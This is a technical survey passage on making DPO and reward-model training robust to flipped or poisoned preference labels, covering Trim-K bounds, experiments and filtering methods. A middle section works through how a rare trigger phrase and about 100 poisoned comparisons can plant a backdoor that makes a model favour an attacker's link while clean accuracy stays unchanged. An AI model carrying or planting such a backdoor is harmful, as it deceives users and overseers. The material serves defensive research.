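Yang and colleagues bound how far an attacker who reverses up to $K$ labels can move a log-linear policy from the one DPO would have learned from the clean labels, whereas the offline and online guarantees bound how much reward a learner loses. Their bounds hold for any choice of $K$ labels, even if the attacker knows the defence. Theory on how much poisoned data an attacker needs is incomplete, but one result shows that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them.

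### A flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector

For a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts the comparison's DPO gradient by $\beta v$, whatever the current parameters. The flip changes the sign of both the feature difference $v$ and the margin $z$, so the gradient goes from $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$ to $\beta(\sigma(-z)-1)(-v)=\beta\sigma(z)v$.

The length of this shift, $s=\beta\|v\|$, is the comparison's impact score. The score is the same whichever response the label favours, so a learner can compute every score before training, even from a corrupted dataset. If an attacker flips $K$ of $n$ labels, the average gradient moves by at most the sum of the $K$ largest scores divided by $n$. The attacker reaches that limit if the $K$ feature differences all point the same way.

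### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Unlike trimmed maximum likelihood, it chooses which comparisons to remove without using their labels, so an attacker can't change that choice by flipping labels.

But the comparisons with the highest scores are the ones whose two responses differ most in feature space, and they may be the most informative. Soft-Trim-K therefore keeps them at reduced weight. The comparison ranked $r$ among the top $K$ gets the weight

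$$w_r=\exp\!\big(-(K+1-r)/\tau\big),$$

and all others keep a weight of 1. A small temperature $\tau$ makes this almost the same as Trim-K, and a large one makes it almost the same as ordinary DPO.

### The gradient bound

Let $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the scores in descending order. Yang and colleagues compare the gradient that Trim-K uses on the attacked data with the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset. The two differ by at most

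$$\underbrace{B_{\mathrm{clean}}}_{\text{clean-data bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{n-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

The clean-data bias is the largest change that trimming would cause if no label were wrong. The second term covers flips among the remaining comparisons, which all have scores of at most $s_{(K+1)}$.

Computing the exact bias would require the clean labels, so they also give an upper limit that uses only the scores:

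$$B_{\mathrm{clean}}\le\frac{1}{n}\Big(K\,s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^K s_{(j)}\Big).$$

The sum accounts for the gradients that trimming removes, and the other term accounts for the extra weight each remaining comparison gets in the average.

This limit already contains $\frac1n\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}$, which is the most an attacker can do to ordinary DPO. The score-only bound for Trim-K is therefore never better than the corresponding bound with no defence. The same is true of the score-only bound for Soft-Trim-K. Yang and colleagues do not make this comparison, though they say their theorem does not rank methods. Any proof that trimming helps has to use the actual clean-data bias.

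Trimming also works only if the scores are unequal. The surviving-attack term is smaller than the undefended limit only if $s_{(K+1)}$ is less than $(n-K)/n$ times the average of the top $K$ scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs that differ only in length, suppose every pair has the same score. After 200 chosen flips, the split is 700 to 300. Removing 200 comparisons without regard to their labels leaves about 560 to 240, and the false reward gap stays at 0.85.

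### An example with ten comparisons

Suppose ten comparisons have scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the attacker may flip two labels. Suppose also that all the clean feature differences point the same way, which makes the attack as strong as possible. At the start of training every margin is zero, so a clean comparison with score $s$ contributes $-0.5s$ to the gradient. The average contribution is $-0.32$, which is negative, so training moves in the right direction.

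Without a defence, the attacker flips the two comparisons with the highest scores. This shifts the average gradient by $(2.0+1.6)/10=0.36$, to $+0.04$, so training starts in the wrong direction.

Trim-2 removes those two comparisons. On the other eight, the clean gradient would be $-0.175$, a bias of 0.145. The attacker's best remaining choice is to flip the two comparisons with a score of 0.5, which adds $1.0/8=0.125$ and brings the gradient to $-0.05$. Training still moves in the right direction, but slowly. The table also gives the figures for Soft-Trim-2 with $\tau=1$.

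| | No defence | Trim-2 | Soft-Trim-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-data bias at the start | 0 | 0.145 | 0.105 |
| Largest surviving attack | 0.360 | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| Total at the start | 0.360 | 0.270 | 0.233 |
| Bound from scores alone | 0.360 | 0.585 | 0.708 |

Both defences help at the starting point, although the bounds from scores alone suggest they hurt. But the theorem covers every parameter in a region around that point. If the region includes parameters at which the policy contradicts all the clean labels, the bias of Trim-2 reaches about 0.3 and the total about 0.43, which is worse than with no defence. If nobody attacks, the defence adds bias without any benefit.

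### From gradients to parameters and policies

A gradient error accumulates over training unless the curvature of the loss counteracts it. Let $\Delta$ be the bound on the gradient error, $\mu$ the smallest curvature of the trimmed loss, and $h$ the step size. Each step multiplies the distance between the attacked and clean parameters by at most $1-h\mu$ and adds at most $h\Delta$. Summing the geometric series gives, after any number of steps,

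$$\|\theta_{\mathrm{attacked}}-\theta_{\mathrm{clean}}\|\le\frac{\Delta}{\mu}.$$

The average KL divergence between the two policies is then at most $\frac12(\Delta/\mu)^2$, because feature vectors of length at most 1 limit how fast a log-linear policy can change. Soft-Trim-K has bounds of the same form.

Several assumptions carry these results:

- The policy is log-linear, with fixed features of length at most 1.
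- The attacker changes only labels, and at most $K$ of them.
- Both training runs start from the same parameters and use full-batch gradient descent with small steps.
- All parameters that either run visits stay within a distance $R$ of the reference parameters.
- The comparisons that remain after trimming cover every direction in which training moves.

The limit on distance matters because the logistic function flattens out at large margins. Yang and colleagues show that, without a lower limit on curvature, the distance can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

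The parameter bound can be loose, as in the paper's main experiment, which has 384 features, $\beta=1$ and 30% of labels flipped. The clean DPO solution lies about 20 from the reference, so $R$ must be at least 20. If $s$ is the highest score left after trimming, the surviving-attack term is $3s/7$, and the curvature $\mu$ is at most $s^2/384$ times the slope of the logistic function at a margin of $20s$. The ratio of the surviving-attack term to $\mu$ is therefore at least about 15,000, with the minimum at $s\approx0.08$. Two points within 20 of the reference are at most 40 apart, and the distances measured for Trim-K under the two chosen attacks were 8 and 32.

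Yang and colleagues also add a penalty of $\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$, where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference parameter vector. The penalty raises the curvature to $\mu+\lambda$ but adds as much as $\lambda R$ to the bias. With their $\lambda=0.001$, it supplies nearly all the guaranteed curvature. The bound falls a great deal, but with $s=0.5$ the surviving attack alone contributes about 210 to it.

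### Results with 30% of labels flipped

The experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. A small sentence-embedding model supplied 384 features, and training adjusted only the weight on each. The experimenters flipped 48,000 labels either at random, on the comparisons with the highest scores, or in a targeted attack that pushed training towards a policy the attacker chose.

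The metric is the KL divergence from the clean DPO policy, computed over 100 candidate responses to each of 5,000 held-out prompts. Lower values are better and mean the policy is closer to ordinary DPO, but the metric does not directly measure response quality. In the column without an attack, the defender correctly sets $K=0$.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | High-impact flips | Targeted attack |
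|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
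| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K lowered the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 in a favorable case, where the attacker flipped exactly the 48,000 comparisons that Trim-K removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, since Trim-K had the same divergence on clean labels with $K=48{,}000$. Soft-Trim-K reached 0.007 on clean labels but 0.064 under the attack, because it kept the flipped comparisons at reduced weight.

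Under the targeted attack, which is a harder test, trimming without the penalty made the outcome worse. Only 42% of the flipped comparisons were among the top 48,000 scores, so Trim-K removed about 20,000 flipped labels and 28,000 clean ones. The flipped share of the data fell from 30% to 25%, but the policy moved further from the clean policy.

Most of the improvement under this attack came from the penalty, which lowered the divergence of DPO from 0.289 to 0.1296. Adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.1176 and Soft-Trim-K to 0.1232, reductions of 9.3% and 4.9%. These gains depend on the scores, since removing the same number of comparisons at random instead gave a divergence 0.009 higher on average over ten trials. On clean data and under random flips, however, random removal did better than removal by score, which fits the suspicion that high-scoring comparisons are more useful to the learner.

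WDPO and KLDPO did slightly better still under the targeted attack. But they ended about 0.09 from the clean policy even without an attack, and their results barely changed between columns. Stability alone is weak evidence of robustness, because a method that learned little from any labels would show the same pattern.

rDPO did best under random flips, with a quarter of DPO's divergence. In the language-model experiments of Nishimori and colleagues it had no such advantage, even when it knew the true flip rate. The setting here is much closer to its theory, with a log-linear policy and 100,000 training steps. Under the targeted attack rDPO's divergence was nearly four times DPO's, which agrees with the earlier calculation that the correction enlarges errors from chosen flips.

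### Smaller attacks and a misjudged K

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack with 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets. They measured divergence over only the two responses in each held-out pair, so their values cannot be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
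| | 10% | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Helpful–harmless | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 10% | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 10% | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

When the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, the penalized methods ended at least twice as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO on SHP, helpful–harmless and UltraFeedback. The bias from the penalty was larger than the damage from the attack. At 10%, the penalized methods were still worse on two of the datasets, and they outperformed undefended DPO on all three only at 20%. Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. A developer who expects an attacker to control a few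 percent of the labels would do better with plain DPO on this measure.

The guarantee requires $K$ to be at least the true number of flips, which a defender would rarely know. One experiment tested the effect of a wrong guess by fixing the true share of flipped labels at 20% and varying the assumed share from 0 to 32%. Without the penalty, a larger $K$ generally worsened the results. On the helpful–harmless data, Trim-K's divergence rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 at an assumed share of 32%. With the penalty, it hardly changed, from 0.064 to 0.063.

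They also chose $K$ by its results on held-out pairs, using the clean policy as a reference. This procedure selected no trimming in 16 of 18 cases for the two methods without the penalty, and 32%, the largest value available, in 15 of 18 cases for the penalized methods. Neither choice matches the true 20%, and a real defender has no clean policy to use as a reference.

When the policy is a neural network, flipping a label no longer shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The shift is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which changes during training. Yang and colleagues give no guarantee for this case, but they tested a network with eight hidden units on top of fixed features, with 30% of labels flipped in a targeted attack. Trim-K with the penalty gave a divergence of 0.115 when its scores were computed once at the start, compared with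 0.141 for the penalty alone. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the 0.115 to 0.106.

### Is it the first defence of its kind?

Yang and colleagues believe their work is the first to design DPO methods against adversaries who choose which labels to flip. They class earlier studies as mainly about random noise or shifts in preferences, and they mistakenly put the work of Mandal and colleagues under random noise, when its attack model is strong contamination. Mandal and colleagues study RLHF, so their work does not contradict the claim about DPO, but it does contradict Yang and colleagues' broader statement that offline RLHF lacked defences against adversaries.

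Zhou and colleagues' 2025 analysis of privacy and corruption had already bounded the suboptimality gap of log-linear policies under strong contamination of the labels. When no labels are flipped for privacy, their loss is the ordinary DPO loss with a limit on the size of the parameters, so the theorem covers DPO with almost no added defence. *SquareχPO*, by Zhou and colleagues, extended guarantees for direct methods beyond linear models, but only against Huber contamination of labels. The influence-function theorem in Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder-DPO, which also came earlier, covers only very small contamination.

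Trim-K's claim to be first therefore holds only in a narrow sense. It appears to be the first DPO defence that uses the constant gradient shift to bound the effect of every possible set of $K$ flips. It bounds distance from the clean DPO policy, whereas the earlier 2025 analysis bounds lost reward, which is more relevant to a developer who cares about reward.

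## Why these guarantees still permit trigger backdoors

A policy can meet most of these guarantees and still misbehave whenever a prompt contains a rare phrase that an attacker chose. Such a trigger backdoor barely lowers the average reward, because honest users almost never type the phrase. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) notes that experimenters have planted backdoors through both RLHF and DPO, and *GREAT* (2025) cites attacks that poisoned as little as 1–5% of the data.

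### What the guarantees measure

The suboptimality gap averages lost reward over clean prompts. If a share $q$ of clean prompts contains the trigger and a bad response lowers the reward by at most $B$, the backdoor adds at most $qB$ to the gap. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million and $B = 10$, that is at most 0.00001. At 1% corruption, the offline bounds are of order 0.1 or more, so they can't rule out a loss this small.

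Bounds on the estimated reward have a similar limitation. When coverage is not uniform, Mandal and colleagues prove only that the estimate's average log-likelihood exceeds that of the true parameters by at most a small amount. If clean comparisons never vary in some direction, every weight in that direction fits them equally well.

### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model has two features. The first is the quality of the response. The second is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and the response links to the attacker's website, and 0 otherwise. The second feature has to depend on both prompt and response, because a feature of the prompt alone would have the same value for both responses in a comparison and cancel when their rewards are subtracted. The true weights are 1 for the first feature and −3 for the second.

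There are 9,900 clean comparisons without the trigger, each between two responses that differ by 1 in quality. The better response wins about 7,238 of them. The attacker adds 100 comparisons whose prompts contain the trigger and whose responses are equally good, and labels the one with the link as the winner. With $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, the total loss is

$$7{,}238\,\ell(\theta_1)+2{,}662\,\ell(-\theta_1)+100\,\ell(\theta_2).$$

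The two weights never appear in the same term, so the fitted weight on quality is 1 with or without the attack, and the poisoned comparisons alone determine $\theta_2$. The loss falls as $\theta_2$ grows, so if the learner caps weights at 10, the fitted value is 10 instead of −3. On prompts with the trigger, the model prefers a response with the link unless the alternative is more than 10 units better. Accuracy on clean comparisons stays at 73%.

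Trimmed maximum likelihood drops the comparisons that the model explains worst, and the poisoned ones are never among them.

| Comparisons | Number | Likelihood before the model learns the trigger | Likelihood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, better response won | 7,238 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Clean, worse response won | 2,662 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Poisoned | 100 | 0.50 | 0.99995 |

Trimming 1% of the data removes about 100 honest minority labels. Refitting then raises the weight on quality to 1.04 and leaves the trigger's weight at 10. Trim-K does no better, because it ranks comparisons by the length of their feature differences, and here every length is 1.

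Adding clean data does not necessarily help either. Suppose the learner adds a penalty of $\frac12\theta_2^2$ to the total loss instead of capping the weight. With $m$ poisoned comparisons, the fitted weight solves $m\,\sigma(-\theta_2)=\theta_2$, which gives 0.4 for one poisoned comparison, 1.6 for ten and 3.4 for a hundred. The number of clean comparisons does not appear in this equation, so it matters only if the developer strengthens the penalty as the dataset grows.

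An attacker needs control over prompts or responses to introduce a new trigger phrase. One who can only flip labels has to use a rare pattern that the data already contain.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this separation for linear models. If clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the direction of the poisoned example, adding that example to the training data does not change the best model's predictions on clean inputs. The theorems use hinge and squared losses instead of the Bradley–Terry loss, but the example above separates in the same way.

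The full estimator of Mandal and colleagues filters the features before it trims. This filtering might delete the poisoned comparisons, and it can also delete honest ones about a rare subject. But the theorem gives no guarantee when the clean data has no variance in some direction.

### The exception under uniform coverage

Mandal and colleagues bound the error of the whole parameter vector under uniform coverage, and a small enough bound would rule out this backdoor. For example, an error of at most 0.5 would put the trigger's weight between −3.5 and −2.5. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the estimated reward gap between any two responses would then be off by at most 1, even when the prompt contains the trigger.

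The theorem does not apply here because its coverage condition fails in the trigger's direction. The condition requires a mean squared feature difference of at least $5\varepsilon L$ in every direction, but in clean data this is zero for feature two. To meet the condition at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1$, at least one in twenty clean comparisons would have to contain the trigger and offer the link in exactly one response, which would make the phrase too common to serve as a secret trigger.

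The weaker condition on the relative condition number can hold because feature two is always zero on clean prompts, but the condition then gives no protection against the backdoor. Pessimism doesn't help either, since the trigger's weight has no effect on average reward over clean prompts.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a learning problem allows a backdoor. They consider binary classification where some classifier $h^*$ in the learner's class labels every input correctly. The attacker takes inputs of one class, applies a patch that does not change their true label, and adds them to the training set with the opposite label. The learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. The attack succeeds if that classifier fits all the training data and gives patched test inputs the attacker's label with high probability,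 however many clean examples the learner collects.

Their answer depends on whether the class can fit extra behaviour on inputs that do not appear in clean data. A class can memorize $k$ sets on top of $h^*$ if there are $k$ disjoint, non-empty sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, the class contains a classifier that gives those labels and agrees with $h^*$ on clean data with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$. It never exceeds the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

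Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor exists exactly when the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets the attacker can reach with a valid patch. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ different backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples in their construction depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate but not on the size of the clean dataset, so the poisoned share approaches zero as the clean dataset grows.

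For linear classifiers with $d$ features whose clean data lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least $d-s$. In the example with quality and a link, $d=2$ and $s=1$, so the capacity is at least 1, which is enough for one backdoor.

The capacity can be zero, for example when the classifiers are half-spaces with boundaries through the origin and clean data can appear in every part of a convex region. Tilting the boundary then changes the label of some clean inputs, so no other classifier in the class agrees with $h^*$ on all clean inputs. For other classes, the capacity can be positive even when clean data cover the whole input space. If a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 may switch labels up to $d$ times and the true one switches $s$ times, the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. Each spare pair of switches lets the classifier change its label at a single point,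 where clean data fall with probability zero.

Zero capacity also gives limited protection, because it requires every possible backdoor to change some clean predictions, but perhaps on only one input in a billion. The impossibility theorem guarantees that the attack fails for some size of clean dataset, but that size may be far larger than any real dataset. Neither theorem covers noisy preference labels, because no classifier predicts them perfectly. Extending the theorems to preference learning is therefore an analogy, though the two-feature example shows the same mechanism.

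### Learning safely and finding the poison

Manoj and Blum also show that learning a backdoor-robust classifier, one that gives the correct label under every valid patch, is nearly equivalent to filtering out enough of the corrupted examples.

If at most a third of the data are corrupted, a filter can be used to train a robust classifier, provided it keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a dataset that some classifier fits well under every patch. The robust classifier is trained on the worst patch for each remaining example. Conversely, a learner that tolerates a corrupted share of $2\alpha$ can be used to build a filter for datasets with a corrupted share of $\alpha$, provided $\alpha$ is at most one sixth. This filter can miss some corrupted examples, as long as training on the examples it keeps produces a robust classifier.

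These results assume the learner knows the set of valid patches and has enough clean data for robust training to generalize. The equivalence concerns the amount of data needed, and extends to computing time only if the learner can efficiently minimize error under the worst patch. For images, the valid patches might be all changes below a certain size. For language models, they would have to include any phrase, writing style or topic an attacker might use, and some of these legitimately change which response is better.

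### Very large models

A large language model should have plenty of capacity, since it has billions of parameters and can receive far more strings of text than any preference dataset contains. Manoj and Blum prove that in linear models with many more features than the clean data use, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions the clean data leave unused.

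The theorem is less informative about how many poisoned examples an attack needs. It guarantees success with a number on the order of the VC dimension divided by the permitted failure rate, but fewer may be enough. For 384 features and a failure rate of 10%, that number is about 3,850, ignoring constants. For a network with billions of parameters, it would probably exceed the size of any preference dataset. Peinemann and colleagues prove that a single example with a large enough norm is sufficient for linear models and, under further conditions, for networks with ReLU activations. They do not study whether an outlier filter would detect it.

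*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons only a small share $\pi$ of one class. The model is a single neuron with a linear and a quadratic term, trained on two Gaussian clusters. With frozen features, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If the quadratic feature aligns with the trigger, the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, because the poison gives the feature a weight proportional to $\pi$ times the squared strength, and the feature's response to the trigger is also proportional to the squared strength. The trigger's effect is therefore proportional to $\pi$ times the fourth power of its strength.

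The table applies their formulas for small $\pi$ to a problem with 93% clean accuracy and a target success rate of 90%. Trigger strength is measured in standard deviations of the clean data.

| Poisoned share of the class | Strength needed, frozen features | Strength needed, learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

In both cases, clean accuracy changes only by order $\pi^2$. On Gaussian data fitted to images of handwritten digits, with a trigger of strength 1 and a poisoned share of 1%, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% of the time without it.

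Most theorems about robust DPO assume log-linear policies with frozen features. If the one-neuron result carries over to language models, those theorems cover the setting in which backdoors are harder to plant. That is a large extrapolation, particularly because a trigger phrase has no obvious strength in standard deviations.

Seddik and Seddik also present their result as a theoretical counterpart to an empirical finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes. The formula only partly supports this, because if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows a hundredfold, $\pi$ falls by a factor of 100 and the trigger must become about three times as strong.

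### What a stronger guarantee would have to assume

A developer could seek a separate guarantee for each of several groups of prompts instead of one for the average over all prompts. If the target policy is the best one for every prompt, an average gap of 0.01 already implies a gap of at most 1 on a group that makes up 1% of prompts. To get a tighter bound, the developer would have to specify the groups in advance and collect more honest comparisons in each than the attacker controls. The developer can't do either for a group defined by a phrase that only the attacker knows.

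Guarantees for individual inputs do not require naming groups. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train classifiers on random subsamples of the data with added noise and average their predictions. They bound how much an attacker could change the distribution of these noisy samples. The prediction for an input is certified if the most likely class remains the most likely under every change within that bound.

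The certificate requires limits on the number of corrupted training examples, on how far the attacker may alter each one, and on the size of the trigger in the test input. It can also require training each classifier on very little data. Suppose an attacker alters 10 of 10,000 comparisons and each classifier trains on 100 random ones. About 90% of the classifiers then train on no corrupted comparisons, so the attack can shrink the leading class's margin by at most 19 percentage points. If the attacker alters 100 comparisons, each classifier must train on only ten to keep the same protection. The method covers classification, so certifying a preference between two given responses would not certify what a policy writes.

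Limiting the model's capacity requires an assumption about how clearly clean data separate. For linear classifiers, Manoj and Blum consider data that some classifier separates with a margin of $\gamma$, and triggers that move an input by at most $\gamma$. If the learner limits the weight vector's length to $1/\gamma$, some training loss is unavoidable once enough of the data is poisoned, so a loss above zero reveals the attack. This test doesn't work for preference labels, because honest disagreement keeps the loss above zero even on clean data.

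Data augmentation can provide the missing coverage if the developer knows roughly what the trigger looks like. Manoj and Blum prove that a learner who trains against every valid patch can either obtain a robust classifier or reject the dataset as corrupted. In preference data, however, the new comparisons have to include the unwanted behaviour as well as the trigger. If the trigger is added to ordinary prompts but neither response contains the attacker's link, feature two is still zero for both responses, and its weight remains undetermined.

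In the two-feature example, honest annotators would choose the response with the link 4.7% of the time. Adding about 110 honest comparisons of this kind to the attacker's 100 would bring the trigger's weight to zero. With 500 honest comparisons the weight would be −1.3, and with 5,000 it would be −2.6, close to the true −3.

Trusted data help only if they include the trigger. On a trusted test set without it, a model with a trigger weight of 10 has the same accuracy as one with a weight of −3, however large the set is. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with access to the model's weights can reconstruct the rule that activates the backdoor from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender can run the same training procedure that the attacker used to turn labelled examples into a model that recognizes triggers. An attacker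 therefore cannot use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack success and reconstruction rose together when the rule was learnable and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. Kaneko extends the argument to poisoned preference pairs. The argument does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or who use a secret key to optimize the poisoned inputs.

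The defender also needs examples labelled as triggered or not, and the theorem gives no method for getting them. A poisoned preference dataset contains triggered prompts, but they aren't marked, so the defender must first solve the filtering problem.

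## Experiments on filtering and reweighting suspect comparisons

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can delete the comparisons the model fits worst, or give them less weight. The evidence that this helps in large networks comes mainly from experiments in which researchers deliberately flipped some labels.

### How much random flips hurt

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (*Two Minds Better Than One*, 2025) trained reward models with 3 billion parameters and measured their accuracy at ranking test pairs. Liang and colleagues trained policies with DPO and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' responses with reference responses. The table gives the accuracy or win rate, in percent, for training without any defence.

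| Model and test | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, helpful–harmless, held-out pairs | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| Reward model, Skywork data, RewardBench pairs | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |
| DPO, Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| DPO, Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
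| DPO, Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |

The damage from the same flip rate varies widely. With 20% flips, accuracy falls by less than 2 points on the helpful–harmless data and by 14 points on Skywork, a more carefully curated dataset. Performance falls more on summaries than on conversations. In Zhang and colleagues' own DPO runs, 40% flips lowered the win rate from 68.5% to 46.5% for summaries and from 86.0% to 78.5% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. For harmlessness it rose from 71% to 76%, because ties became much more common. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 10% more noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%, but none of these drops is that steep. Their 90.6% is also a published score for another team's model, so differences in training may explain part of the first drop in that row.

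A modest loss of reward-model accuracy can do much more harm once a policy is trained against the reward model. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one policy with a reward model learned from unaltered labels and another with a reward model learned from data in which 30% of the labels were flipped. The first policy had a win rate of 74.3% and the second 48.7%. The second policy's scores from a separate reward model, which stood in for human judgement, fell late in training, and that policy also moved further from the reference.

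*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) varied the flip rate in simulated robotics while holding the number of labels fixed. A robot arm learned to press a button with 99.9% success at 10% flips, 92.2% at 20% and 38.8% at 30%. Doubling the number of labels at 30% raised success to 80.0%. The rDPO bound implies that 30% flips require 2.25 times as many comparisons as 20% flips, so doubling should recover most of the loss between those rates, and it roughly did. These robots were already trained with RIME's filter, so the figures show the damage that remained after filtering.

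### The small-loss principle

Most filters rely on neural networks learning patterns shared by many examples before they memorize exceptions. If 20% of the labels in a group of similar comparisons are flipped, the correct labels outweigh them early in training. When the margin reaches 1, the correct labels have a loss of 0.31 and the flipped ones 1.31. Later the network fits individual comparisons until both losses approach zero, and the difference disappears. A filter therefore has to act before the model memorizes the flipped labels.

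DPO's decline during training fits this account. In Liang and colleagues' summarization task with 20% of the preference labels flipped, the win rate of Mistral-7B trained with DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass over the data to 48.6% after three.

Zhang and colleagues tested the principle on helpful–harmless data without adding label flips. They ranked comparisons by their average loss during training and trained a reward model on the half with the lowest loss. The resulting policy won 64% of its comparisons for harmlessness, against 40% for a policy whose reward model was trained on all the data. For helpfulness, the win rates were 41% and 32%. The low-loss half probably contains fewer errors, but it also contains fewer close calls, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

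### RIME: two thresholds

RIME turns the principle into a rule for keeping, discarding or reversing each label. Before any labels arrive, its reward model learns to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so its first judgements are not random. At each later update, it does the following:

1. Compute the loss of every comparison.
2. Keep comparisons whose loss is below a lower threshold.
3. Reverse labels whose loss is above $3\ln 10\approx 6.9$, meaning that the model gives them a probability below one in a thousand.
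4. Train on the kept and reversed comparisons and leave out the rest.

The lower threshold is

$$-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}+\beta_t s,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest loss among the trusted comparisons at the last update. If every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$, the model gives it a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. The reversed label then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so its loss is at least about $-\ln\rho+\rho/2$. With $\rho=0.1$, correct labels lie below 0.1 and flipped ones above 2.35. The last term adds tolerance when the robot meets new behaviour. In it, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training.

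The gap closes at $\rho=\ln 2\approx 0.69$, the loss on a label when the model gives each choice a probability of one half. The derivation therefore assumes that the model already ranks every correctly labeled pair in the right order. It also doesn't allow for honest labels that disagree with the majority. The main experiments had no such labels, because a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward before the random flips.

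With 30% of the preference labels flipped, PEBBLE, the algorithm that RIME modifies, had an average return of 431 on a walking task. Adding the warm start raised this to 483, adding the lower threshold raised it to 693, and adding label reversal raised it to 741. The last gain, 48, is small compared with the standard deviation across runs, which was about 140 to 170. A simpler method that drops a gradually growing share of the highest-loss comparisons, up to 30%, reached 572. On a four-legged robot, it nearly matched RIME, with a return of 295 compared with 301.

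In an early test of label reversal in language models, Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) that training improved when they reversed the labels with the least agreement among several reward models. Reversal helps only when most of the selected labels are wrong, and later measurements suggest that this depends heavily on the model that selects them. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, flipped labels made up 60% of the fifth of comparisons with the highest loss under their method, but only 34% under DPO. Reversing that fifth under DPO would have left 66% of its labels wrong. The newer language-model filters described below delete suspect labels rather than reversing them.

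### Peer selection by two or three models

A model that chooses its own training data tends to keep labels that agree with its mistakes. Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains two reward models that choose data for each other:

1. At the start of each pass, sort the comparisons from the largest reward margin to the smallest, so that easy ones come first.
2. In each batch, let each model select the comparisons with the lowest loss, leaving out a fixed share.
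3. Train each model on the other's selection.
4. At the end, keep whichever model does better on held-out data.

The experiments left out 20% of the comparisons when the rate of added flips was 0% or 20%, and 30% when it was 40%. Models trained on the helpful–harmless data with 40% flips had the following accuracies on RewardBench, a benchmark that differs from the training data.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
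|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 |
| One model selects its own data | 67.6 |
| Easy-to-hard order, no deletion | 71.5 |
| Peer selection, no ordering | 72.3 |
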